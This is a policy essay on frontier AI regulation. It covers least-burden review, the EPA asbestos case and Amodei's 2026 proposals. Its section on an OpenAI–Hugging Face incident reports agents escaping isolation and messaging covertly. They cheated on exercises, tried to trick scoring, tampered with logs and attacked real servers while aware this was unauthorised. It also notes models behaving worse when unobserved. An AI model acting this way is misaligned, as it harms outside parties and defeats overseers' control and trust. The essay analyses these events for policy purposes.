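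Order 12866 is still in force, with changes. A February 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) amended its definition of "agency" to bring independent regulators under White House review. Trump also revoked President Biden's 2023 revisions to the review process, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records. Biden had raised the threshold for the closest scrutiny from $100 million to $200 million in yearly economic effect. *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list from OIRA, the White House office that runs the reviews, again uses $100 million. OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* shows a proposed rule on fees that arrived on 20 August 2026.

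The order covers federal agencies, so it doesn't bind Congress or California. It also concerns rules of general application, not letters to a single company like the one that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nobody can sue to enforce the order, because it creates no legal rights.

A newer order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Trump, 2025), instead requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's cost. This limits the total burden but doesn't require agencies to check whether the remaining rules still achieve their aims. An agency could comply by repealing ten useful rules, which the minimum burden principle would not support.

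The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the version most useful to people who design AI tests. Congress enacted a "least burdensome" provision for medical devices in 1997 and later extended it twice, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Least Burdensome Provisions for Medical Devices*. FDA's *The Least Burdensome Provisions* defines the term as "the minimum amount of information necessary" to answer a regulatory question, supplied in the most efficient way at the right time. The principle applies before and after a device goes on sale, and the FDA stresses that it doesn't change the standard for approval or the need for valid scientific evidence.

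So "burden" here means the work of proving that a device is safe and effective enough, and the required level of safety stays the same. An AI regulator could do the same by accepting old test results when a developer has barely changed a model, or by letting one biological-weapons evaluation serve several agencies. Either would save money, and a dangerous model would still fail.

### The asbestos ban

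In 1976 Congress put the minimum burden principle into the Toxic Substances Control Act. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that a chemical presented an "unreasonable risk", section 6 required it to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". The options ranged from warning labels and record-keeping to limits on particular uses, caps on production and a complete ban.

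The agency chose asbestos as its test case. Manufacturers put this fireproof mineral into brakes, pipes, roofing and insulation, but breathing its fibres can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the tissue around the lungs. The EPA announced its plans in 1979 and had a panel review more than a hundred studies. In 1989 it issued a rule that would end almost all uses in three stages by 1997. It estimated that the rule would cost $450 million to $800 million and save about 200 lives by 2000, or about 150 if it discounted future lives the way economists discount future money.

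Asbestos companies sued, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges' reading of the statute closely matched the formula. Once the EPA had decided what level of risk above zero was acceptable, it had to choose the least burdensome way to reach that level. Because a ban was the most burdensome option on the list, the agency had to meet its heaviest burden of proof to choose one.

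The EPA hadn't done the comparison. It had calculated the effects of two cases, one with no further regulation under the Act and one with no asbestos manufacturing. It had considered labels and stricter workplace rules but rejected them without calculating how many lives they would save or what they would cost. Its five versions of the ban differed only in their dates. The agency reasoned that only a ban would be enough, because no level of exposure was free of risk. The court replied, in effect, that this set the tolerated risk at zero, which Congress had not done. It told the agency to start with the least burdensome option and work upwards, calculating costs and benefits at each step.

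The ruling had other grounds. The EPA had introduced a new method of estimating exposure after its hearings closed, so the companies had no chance to challenge it, and this method raised the estimate of lives saved by more than a third. The agency had also declined to assess the dangers of asbestos substitutes, despite evidence that some might cause cancer and that asbestos-free brakes might cause more road deaths.

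The judges also objected to the cost. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives for $128 million to $227 million. The agency answered that the ban would save many more people after 2000, but it had counted benefits only up to that year. The Fifth Circuit pointed out that a twenty-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the calculation ended. It refused to let uncounted benefits outweigh such high costs when the EPA could have counted them.

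That argument about cost per life is a cost-benefit argument, and it entered the case because the Act forbade only "unreasonable" risks. The court took this to require weighing a risk against the cost of removing it. Cost therefore affected both which risks the EPA could act on and how it could act.

The effect of the least-burden clause is clearest in the ban on asbestos brakes for new cars. Most manufacturers had already moved to safe substitutes, but the court struck down this part of the ban, saying it might have upheld it if the agency had properly considered and rejected lighter measures. The court left in place a ban on products that companies had already stopped making by July 1989 and on new uses of asbestos.

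### Why the agency restricted so few chemicals

When the EPA began its reviews in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already on the market. By 2005 it had used section 6 to restrict only five of these chemicals or chemical groups, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The five were PCBs, CFCs in spray cans, dioxin waste, asbestos and hexavalent chromium. Even this count overstates the EPA's record, because Congress had specifically ordered the PCB rules, a court had overturned most of the asbestos ban, and the dioxin rule concerned one manufacturer's waste. Counts of nine, such as the one in GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), include four new chemicals used in metalworking. The total for existing chemicals was still five when GAO testified in 2009.

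EPA officials told GAO that the legal requirements were largely to blame. The Act let a court strike down a rule that lacked "substantial evidence", a stricter test than most federal rules face. Companies could document a rule's costs more easily than the agency could document its benefits, and officials found it hard to prove that any measure was the least burdensome. *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026) still lists the court's reading of the clause among the law's most debilitating limits.

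The court's ruling can't explain why the agency restricted so few substances before October 1991, though. GAO's *Toxic Substances*, from July 1990, counted only five in fourteen years, when no court had yet interpreted the clause so strictly. The clause itself may have discouraged officials, but they also had other problems.

One was a lack of data about chemicals' risks. The EPA couldn't order a company to test an existing chemical until it had made findings about the chemical's risk or people's exposure to it, and it often needed the tests to make those findings. Such an order could take two to ten years. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) found that the agency had received test results for just 22 chemicals since 1976. In 1998 the EPA found that 43 percent of about 2,900 chemicals produced or imported in large volumes had no public data on any of six basic measures of toxicity and environmental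 behaviour. An agency that doesn't know how dangerous a chemical is can't calculate how much danger would remain under each possible rule.

The EPA also tended to leave chemicals to other laws, such as those on air, water and workplaces. The 1976 Act encouraged this by generally barring the agency from using section 6 if another federal law could reduce the risk sufficiently.

*Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild 2023), however, uses internal EPA records to argue that the least-burden clause and cost-benefit analysis did not doom the asbestos ban. The White House budget office caused the main delay by holding up the ban after lobbying by the asbestos industry. It also pushed the EPA to hand the problem to the workplace safety regulator. The new workplace rules then made the ban look less valuable, because the EPA assumed, despite the doubts of many of its own experts, that employers would follow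 them and that respirators would protect workers.

Rothschild also argues that the EPA made a strong case for the ban look weak by ignoring deaths among the general public, leaving out some diseases and refusing to put a money value on the lives it did count. Rothschild recalculates the figures for the 1984 version, counting about 4,400 deaths avoided and valuing each at $3.7 million. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits come to about $7.5 billion and the costs to $5.8 billion. The cost figure is probably too high, since a cost of $1.9 billion at the EPA's original 10 percent rate, spread evenly over fifteen years, would be about $3 billion at 3 percent. The case for the final 1989 rule is less clear. Valuing its 202 avoided deaths gives benefits of about $330 million against costs of $450 million, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test only if the EPA could also have defended counting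 more deaths.

These calculations rebut the objection that the ban cost too much, but they don't show that it was the least burdensome adequate measure. A ban can be worth far more than it costs even if a strict rule on workplaces and brake repairs would have reduced the risk to an acceptable level for half the money. The EPA also needed figures comparing the ban with such alternatives, which it didn't have in 1991.

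The EPA could have produced them afterwards. Rothschild found that several senior officials thought the agency could repair the rule. Its general counsel, Donald Elliott, believed the judges really wanted some evidence that it had considered less drastic measures. But the staff were demoralised, political appointees showed little interest, and companies were giving up asbestos anyway. Much of this testimony comes from interviews about two decades later, when officials had reasons to defend their records, and it concerns only one substance. It is good evidence that the asbestos ban could have been saved, but not of how many other rules officials never proposed because they expected to lose in court. In 1994 the EPA's toxics office told Congress's auditors that it would probably not attempt comprehensive bans under section 6 again.

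Congress removed the least-burden clause in 2016. The amended Act requires the EPA to disregard cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, and then to regulate until the risk is no longer unreasonable. The agency must still consider costs when it chooses how to regulate, and compare its proposal with "1 or more primary alternative" measures. In return for these and other changes, Democrats accepted wider federal preemption of state rules on chemicals.

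The results since then are mixed. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA had missed most of its new deadlines, partly because of poor workforce planning, so dropping the clause did not make the agency quick. In 2024, however, the EPA issued final rules restricting five existing chemicals, as many as it had restricted in the law's first forty years. One was the type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Companies have challenged several of these rules in court. The change in wording doesn't fully explain the increase, because Congress also gave the EPA deadlines, fees from industry and an easier way to order tests.

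The clause was probably one of several causes. It did the most harm when combined with missing data and strict court review, because each made the others harder to overcome.

### Writing the principle into AI law

Suppose Congress tells the Commerce Department to use the least burdensome measure that adequately protects against catastrophic AI risk, and the department suspends a model that has given testers detailed help with a biological weapon. The developer sues and proposes stronger classifiers, access for vetted customers only, or a slower release. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, the department would have to estimate how much risk each alternative would leave. The EPA lost even with decades of evidence on how asbestos exposure causes disease, and no regulator has comparable evidence for AI.

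Dropping the principle altogether would also be a mistake. If officials had been required to compare the June 2026 order against Anthropic with even one lighter measure, they might have licensed trusted partners before security teams lost access.

Much depends on who bears the burden of proof. The 1976 Act treated new chemicals differently from existing ones. The EPA could restrict a new chemical while it waited for information, if the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. GAO found that by 2005 the agency's reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, compared with five of the 62,000 older ones. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the burden of proof, since about 1,600 of those actions were companies withdrawing their applications, and no customers yet depended on the new products. Unreleased AI models have no dependent customers either, so a regulator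 who acts before release can ask for more evidence without taking anything away from existing users.

Developers also know far more than officials about their own models. A law could require the regulator to show a reasonable basis for thinking a model dangerous, and then require a developer who prefers a lighter safeguard to show that it would work. Rothschild favours putting more of the burden of proof on industry, as European chemicals law does. But developers may be unable to prove a safeguard adequate either, which would keep harmless models off the market. The law could limit that damage by requiring stronger evidence from the regulator for longer delays. For example, a regulator could need modest evidence to hold a model back for two weeks and much stronger evidence to do so for a year.

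The law should also specify how many alternatives a regulator must compare. The Fifth Circuit wrote that the asbestos ban could not stand if "any other regulation" would achieve an acceptable level of risk. Read literally, this lets a challenger defeat a rule by proposing a slightly lighter one that nobody had studied. Federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis has asked for at least three options when a rule can be more or less strict, and a similar number would suit AI. For the suspended model, the options might be better safeguards, restricted access and full suspension. The regulator should estimate the remaining risk under each option as a range, because nobody knows enough to give a single figure, and should explain its reasons.

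All of these comparisons need a target. Because the standard was only "adequate" protection, the EPA and the court argued about the tolerated risk and the choice of measure at the same time. For AI, lawmakers could set a target without stating a probability. They could require, for example, that a publicly available model not give a novice substantial help in making a weapon that could kill thousands. Testers could then check which safeguards meet that standard, and regulators would choose the least burdensome of those.

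Finally, lawmakers have to decide how closely judges should review the regulator's decisions. Courts can reach different outcomes under the same phrase. ELR's *Safe Bldg. Alliance v. EPA* (1988) reports that in 1988 another appeals court upheld the EPA's rules on asbestos in schools. Those rules also had to meet a least-burden requirement, but the agency had not named a single least burdensome response for every hazard. That statute required the EPA to take account of local circumstances in more than 30,000 schools, so a uniform answer would have made little sense. The 1976 Act had no such instruction and set a stricter standard of review. A vague phrase has become even riskier for a regulator since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

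Making the principle unenforceable in court, as Order 12866 does, would protect officials from that risk but leave a company with no remedy against an official who ignored the principle. A better compromise would let a judge check whether the regulator compared a few serious alternatives and gave plausible reasons for its choice. If the comparison was inadequate, the judge could order a new one by a fixed date and leave a temporary restriction in place until then, unless the developer showed that the restriction was clearly unjustified.

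## Starting with limited rules while evidence is gathered

A regulator can compare two safeguards only if someone knows how well each works, and for frontier AI that knowledge is scarce. In January 2026, Amodei argued that advocates should ask for modest rules at first and find out in the meantime whether the evidence justified stronger ones.

1. Nobody yet knows what form the danger will take.
2. Rules written at that stage tend to aim at the wrong things.
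3. A duty to disclose safety practices, test results and incidents produces evidence about where the danger is.
4. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to aim later rules precisely.

Governments should begin with disclosure rules and add to them as evidence comes in. This leaves room for heavy regulation later. He wrote that if truly strong evidence emerged, the rules should be "proportionately strong".

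The argument also needs an assumption that the list leaves out, which is that early mistakes are hard to correct. Suppose a danger has the same small probability in each of the next $N$ years. A rule adopted now would remove a share $e_0$ of it each year, and a better-aimed rule adopted after $w$ years of learning would remove a larger share $e_1$. Leaving aside what the rules cost, waiting removes more risk in total if

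$$(N - w) \times e_1 > N \times e_0$$

If a weak rule adopted now would remove 20 percent of each year's risk, and a stronger rule adopted after a two-year wait would remove 60 percent, then over ten years waiting removes 4.8 years' worth of risk and acting now removes only 2. If only the next three years matter, both remove 0.6 and waiting gains nothing. But lawmakers who could adopt the weak rule now and replace it after two years would do best, removing 5.2 years' worth over the ten. Waiting therefore makes sense only if early rules are hard to replace, cost a lot or make things worse.

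### Why early rules may miss

Amodei says it was clear in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might misbehave on its own, but much less clear how to test for these dangers or reduce them.

Uncertainty about what form the danger will take is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but some precautions help in any case. A developer that protects its model weights from thieves, for example, makes both cyberattacks and biological attacks less likely. Regulators can therefore impose a few binding duties from the start, before they know which dangers are most serious.

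*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that lawmakers who demand strong evidence before they act will systematically neglect risks that are hard to measure or have no precedent. It also points out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning that industries facing regulation can gain from a high standard of proof, but it is imperfect because those industries were disputing evidence that already existed, while much of the evidence about frontier AI did not exist in 2024.

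The best support for the claim that early rules miss their target comes from Anthropic, which has had its own safety policy since 2023. Amodei reports that the company has run into this problem several times. He writes that if a company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, requirements that matter very little will probably take 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks will turn out to be missing from the list. The 95 percent seems to be an illustration, since he gives no record of staff time to support it. If it is about right, a company that spends $20 million on compliance gets $1 million of useful work. A list on which half the effort was useful would achieve as much for $2 million.

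However, Anthropic learned this by writing a list and trying to follow it. That experience supports early rules that are easy to change at least as much as it supports waiting. Amodei answers that a statute is much harder to revise. Lawfare similarly argues that legal definitions of AI may not fit later models. Legislators can partly solve this by letting an agency update the technical details, although American agencies often take a year or more to change a rule.

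### What disclosure can reveal

In 2025 Anthropic argued that published safety frameworks and test results could help policymakers judge whether further regulation was warranted. Outsiders could compare models, see which precautions were common and notice when a company dropped one.

A weakness of this evidence is that it comes from the companies themselves. A developer decides which tests to run, how hard to push the model and what to put in the summary. The laws that passed also require little that the leading companies weren't already doing. CSIS found that the most ambitious state bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. Such laws can force careless companies to publish what the careful ones already do, but they reveal little new about the careful ones.

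Even an honest developer may get misleading results, because a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Amodei writes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release behavioural tests. Anthropic's researchers also altered a test model's internal workings so that it would act as though nobody was evaluating it, and its behaviour got worse. A published report of good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks if the model would behave worse in ordinary use.

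Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell conclude that governments should first regulate in ways that produce evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues make a partly similar case in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. They want scientific evidence to guide AI policy, but they accept that incomplete evidence does not justify inaction. They also want policy to help produce evidence faster, through testing before release, more disclosure, legal protection for outside researchers and monitoring of harms afterwards.

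The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both would have governments require companies to disclose more than they do voluntarily. Neither settles how much evidence should be enough to block a model or slow its development, and people who agree on everything else are likely to disagree about this.

### The cost of learning late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Amodei himself mentions this as one of the difficulties of regulating AI. It counts against the last step of his January argument, because a well-aimed rule may come too late to be practical.

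Collingridge advised choosing decisions whose mistakes people can detect and easily correct. By that standard, waiting is safer for some AI models than for others. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours, but no developer can recall published weights. A government that wants to wait and learn therefore has more reason to look early at the release of powerful open weights.

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes a related "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk at all. Collingridge was concerned mostly with technologies that become entrenched over many years. AI poses a further problem because a model's abilities can improve a lot from one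 release to the next.

Years without a catastrophe don't help much with this dilemma. Suppose somebody thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 2 percent or 0.1 percent. Ten years without one should reduce their confidence in the higher figure only from 50 percent to about 45 percent, so the useful evidence has to come from tests and near misses.

Legislation is slow even when lawmakers agree. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. If the compute used for the largest models grows fivefold a year, it will by then be more than ten times what it was when the legislature voted. The law can still work fairly well because developers write and update their own safety frameworks. A list of required tests would have become outdated over the same period.

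### Rules that can tighten later

Lawmakers can act early without guessing everything in advance. One way is to attach a duty to a measured ability, so that it applies only if a model turns out to have that ability. Many companies already make commitments of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

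A threshold has to leave time to respond. Let $D$ be the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, $d$ the time in which that ability doubles, and $t$ the longest time that could pass between one test and the moment when new safeguards are working. The duty should then begin at

$$D \times 2^{-t/d}$$

If the ability doubles every four months, the company tests every six months and the safeguards take two months to build, then $t$ is eight months. The ability could double twice before the safeguards are ready, so the duty should begin at a quarter of the dangerous level.

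This assumes somebody can measure the ability on a sensible scale. Commenting on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control or even a model's abilities with cyber and biological weapons. The framework would have left a federal office to develop these methods later with the companies the office was measuring. Until such methods exist, a trigger based on ability will work better for some risks than for others. For example, counting the software flaws a model finds is easier than measuring how likely it is to escape control.

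An expiry date can remove an early rule that turns out to be useless, but it can also end a useful one. The American programme for securing chemical plants against terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because Congress didn't renew it in time. An expiry date also does nothing about a danger that the rule missed.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, began by requiring countries to halve their use of certain chemicals and scheduled regular scientific reviews. Its members could then tighten the limits on those chemicals by a large majority vote, without each country having to ratify a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out completely. AI developers change their methods much faster than chemical companies did, but an AI law could have the same structure, with modest duties at first, a fixed date for reviewing the evidence and a quick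 way to strengthen the duties.

Legislators can also grant a power now for later use. The power to order a suspension under the FRONTIER Act, for example, would burden nobody until an official found an imminent danger. Without such a power, the government may have to improvise, as it did with the export controls on Fable 5, which led LawAI to conclude that Congress urgently needs to legislate. But a government could use the power against a company it dislikes, or a court could make it so hard to use that it is practically useless, as happened to some extent with the asbestos law.

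### From transparency to testing

In January 2026, Amodei thought transparency laws were the right place to start. He worried that more prescriptive laws would lead to "safety theater", meaning tests that waste time without making anyone safer. He also said in advance that he would support stronger rules if the evidence changed, so his proposals over the rest of the year are a useful test of the wait-and-learn argument.

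By June, Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here" and that it was time for binding regulation. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He now compared frontier models to aircraft, which an agency has to certify before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test the most powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If a model presented unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release.

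The framework Anthropic published with the essay would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer has more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The compute threshold is ten times lower than California's, but the revenue and spending tests keep the number of companies small. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies covered.

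These companies would have to publish regular risk reports, have an independent evaluator review them, and protect their models and training systems from theft by outsiders and insiders. Penalties would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The framework would limit the blocking power to the four named risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. It also suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter version and adapt it as models and testing methods improve. This is the same argument as in January, but with stricter initial rules.

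The evidence for the June proposal was uneven. Mythos Preview made the cyber risk concrete and immediate, and testers could check for it. But Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous models might come soon after. His framework would still let the government block models on those grounds. With this weaker evidence, a conditional power to block models is easier to defend than a ban, because a developer whose model passes the tests can still release it.

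He also said that a time might come, perhaps soon, when the most powerful systems resembled nuclear materials more than aircraft and would need more aggressive measures. In June he thought it was too early to design them.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Evidence about loss of control also emerged within weeks. In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to test how well several of its models could attack software. It ran many copies as agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions. They left messages for one another on an internal system not meant for this, shared their discoveries and divided up the work. While looking for solutions to the exercises, they then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts models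 and data for AI developers.

Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

OpenAI's account suggests that the cause was cheating that escalated, rather than a grand plan. Its models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and nearly all the exercises discussed on the message board were among these. Most agents had already obtained their answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grading software to check how they had done so. They therefore kept attacking real systems to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the software didn't contain. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but went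 ahead.

The damage was limited. The agents reached some private data at Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its own customers were unaffected. The models were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, in a test where they were told to attack software, so the incident is weak evidence about how a public chatbot behaves. It is much stronger evidence about containment, because OpenAI meant to isolate the agents and failed.

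The incident is also evidence about how much a developer knows of what its agents are doing. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board in late May. In early July, security staff responding to an outage wiped the board without realising what it was, and agents built another within days. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

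Disclosure laws work poorly if the company that has to report doesn't understand what happened. California's law might not have required a report anyway. It requires companies to report a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, and this case may not meet the conditions of its provision on models that deceive their developers.

Staff from METR and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every exercise within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system and tried to tamper with logs. It also notes that OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI had still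 not disclosed everything about the incident.

Other companies besides OpenAI had such problems. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. METR had already documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies in which agents clearly acted against their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log all such cases and investigate the worst ones in depth. That would produce better evidence than a summary of test results, because investigators could examine why a model acted as it did.

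### Slowing the frontier

In September Amodei went further and called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next models, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

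His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies.

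Amodei insisted that this meant neither a halt to training nor an endorsement of earlier calls for a pause. He argued that in 2023 the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong, so extra time would have helped little. By 2026, he said, researchers could learn a great deal from the models, and another year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk. This point sensibly refines the wait-and-learn argument, since time only helps if somebody can learn something in it. But a pause in 2023 might also have given legislators time to prepare, even if researchers learned little from the models.

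Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself. Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because they are backed by serious government penalties. This objection is strong against a voluntary scheme but weaker against Amodei's request that governments make evaluators compulsory. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic was also circulating a draft bill that included a power to block releases.

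In the November essay Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block internal training and use as well as public release. Every frontier company would have to have embedded evaluators. The law would limit how fast AI could improve AI. Capability thresholds would stop a company from training or releasing a more powerful model without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that all this would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

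The speed limit, the newest idea, would require a company that had trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to make future models more capable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposed wait as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen. This partly avoids the problem of defining recursive self-improvement, since the law would postpone a use of the model without having to specify when automation had gone too far. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable, and which uses of the model improve its successor.

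Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the short length to pressure from investors and competitors. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the waiting period but estimates that it would achieve fairly little. If it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks, and the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The model's estimates have very wide ranges, so they are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. Lifland would prefer a pause in AI research while the United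 States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

Amodei's November principles leave more room for other laws than a typical industry proposal would. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, which states could exceed in most areas. He adds that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

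### Were January's two conditions met?

In January Amodei had asked for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, and for enough specificity to write rules with "a chance" of working. He didn't say what test result or accident would satisfy these conditions, which left him to judge when they were met. A law with a measurable trigger would at least let other people check whether its conditions had been met.

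For cyberattacks, the condition about danger was clearly met by June. For loss of control, the danger had become concrete by the end of July, because agents had attacked a real company without being told to. Whether it was also imminent depends on the forecast of six to twelve months, which rests on how fast AI is improving. Part of that forecast has independent support. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. But a forecast of faster progress doesn't by itself show that a later group of agents would behave as badly. The essays cite no comparable event for biological weapons, where the case still depends mainly on what models might enable.

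Some of the proposals met the condition about specificity. The Hugging Face attack showed the need for better isolation, closer monitoring and outside investigators with real access, and a legislature could write those duties now. It also supports requiring risk assessments before internal use, since OpenAI never meant to release the model most responsible. The case for the speed limit is less specific. Nobody has shown that 60 days is enough to discover what is wrong with a new model, which is presumably why the proposal lets an agency change the number. Capability thresholds for training are harder still to specify, because there are no agreed tests for some of the abilities they would have to measure. Lifland expects contested judgement calls about which models to block, but would rather leave them to the government than to the companies.

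Amodei asked for limited rules first and later asked for more, which counts against the suspicion that people who start with limited rules will never go further. He moved from asking for transparency to asking for binding tests in about five months, and called for a slowdown three months after that. He has commercial reasons to want rules that bind his rivals, and Karpf points out that he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Even so, the November principles would restrict his own company's most valuable work.

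The year's events give less support to the idea that disclosure laws will supply the evidence. The evidence that changed his mind seems to have come mostly from Anthropic's own work with its models, an accident at a competitor, and investigators whom OpenAI let in. None of it depended on a filing under state law. Lawmakers who want to learn quickly would do better to start by requiring outside evaluators and incident investigations, and to grant the power to block a model at the same time.

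Congress had enacted none of these things by early December 2026. Even if it passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of the bill's measures would begin after an 18-month delay, in July 2028, two years after the attack on Hugging Face.

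## Whether moderate proposals achieve more than sweeping ones

Supporters of frontier AI regulation have to decide how much to ask for, as well as what would work. In January, Amodei warned them against the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, because in practice it "simply leads to backlash". If he is right, people who want strong rules may achieve more by proposing moderate ones.

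His claim assumes that extreme demands were prominent in 2023 and 2024, that they caused the later turn against AI safety policy, and that moderate demands would have avoided it. The word "simply" suggests that other causes didn't matter much.

### The pause letter and what followed

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. If the laboratories wouldn't do this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for two decades, argued in *Time* that six months was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, and thought governments should be willing to bomb a data centre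 that broke it.

No laboratory paused, but the signatories had also asked for much of what moderates later wanted, including a dedicated regulator, outside audits and liability for harm.

The first premise is therefore true of 2023. It is weaker for 2024, when the main American fight was over SB 1047, which would not have required anyone to stop training models. Mowshowitz calls the bill "remarkably surgical" in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his reply to Amodei's January essay.

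The letter didn't put governments off at first. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The next month 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier AI. The letter may have helped draw governments' attention to the subject, though the success of ChatGPT would have done much of that anyway.

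The political turn against AI regulation came later. In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's order. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. Donald Trump won the presidency in November and revoked the order on his first day in office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

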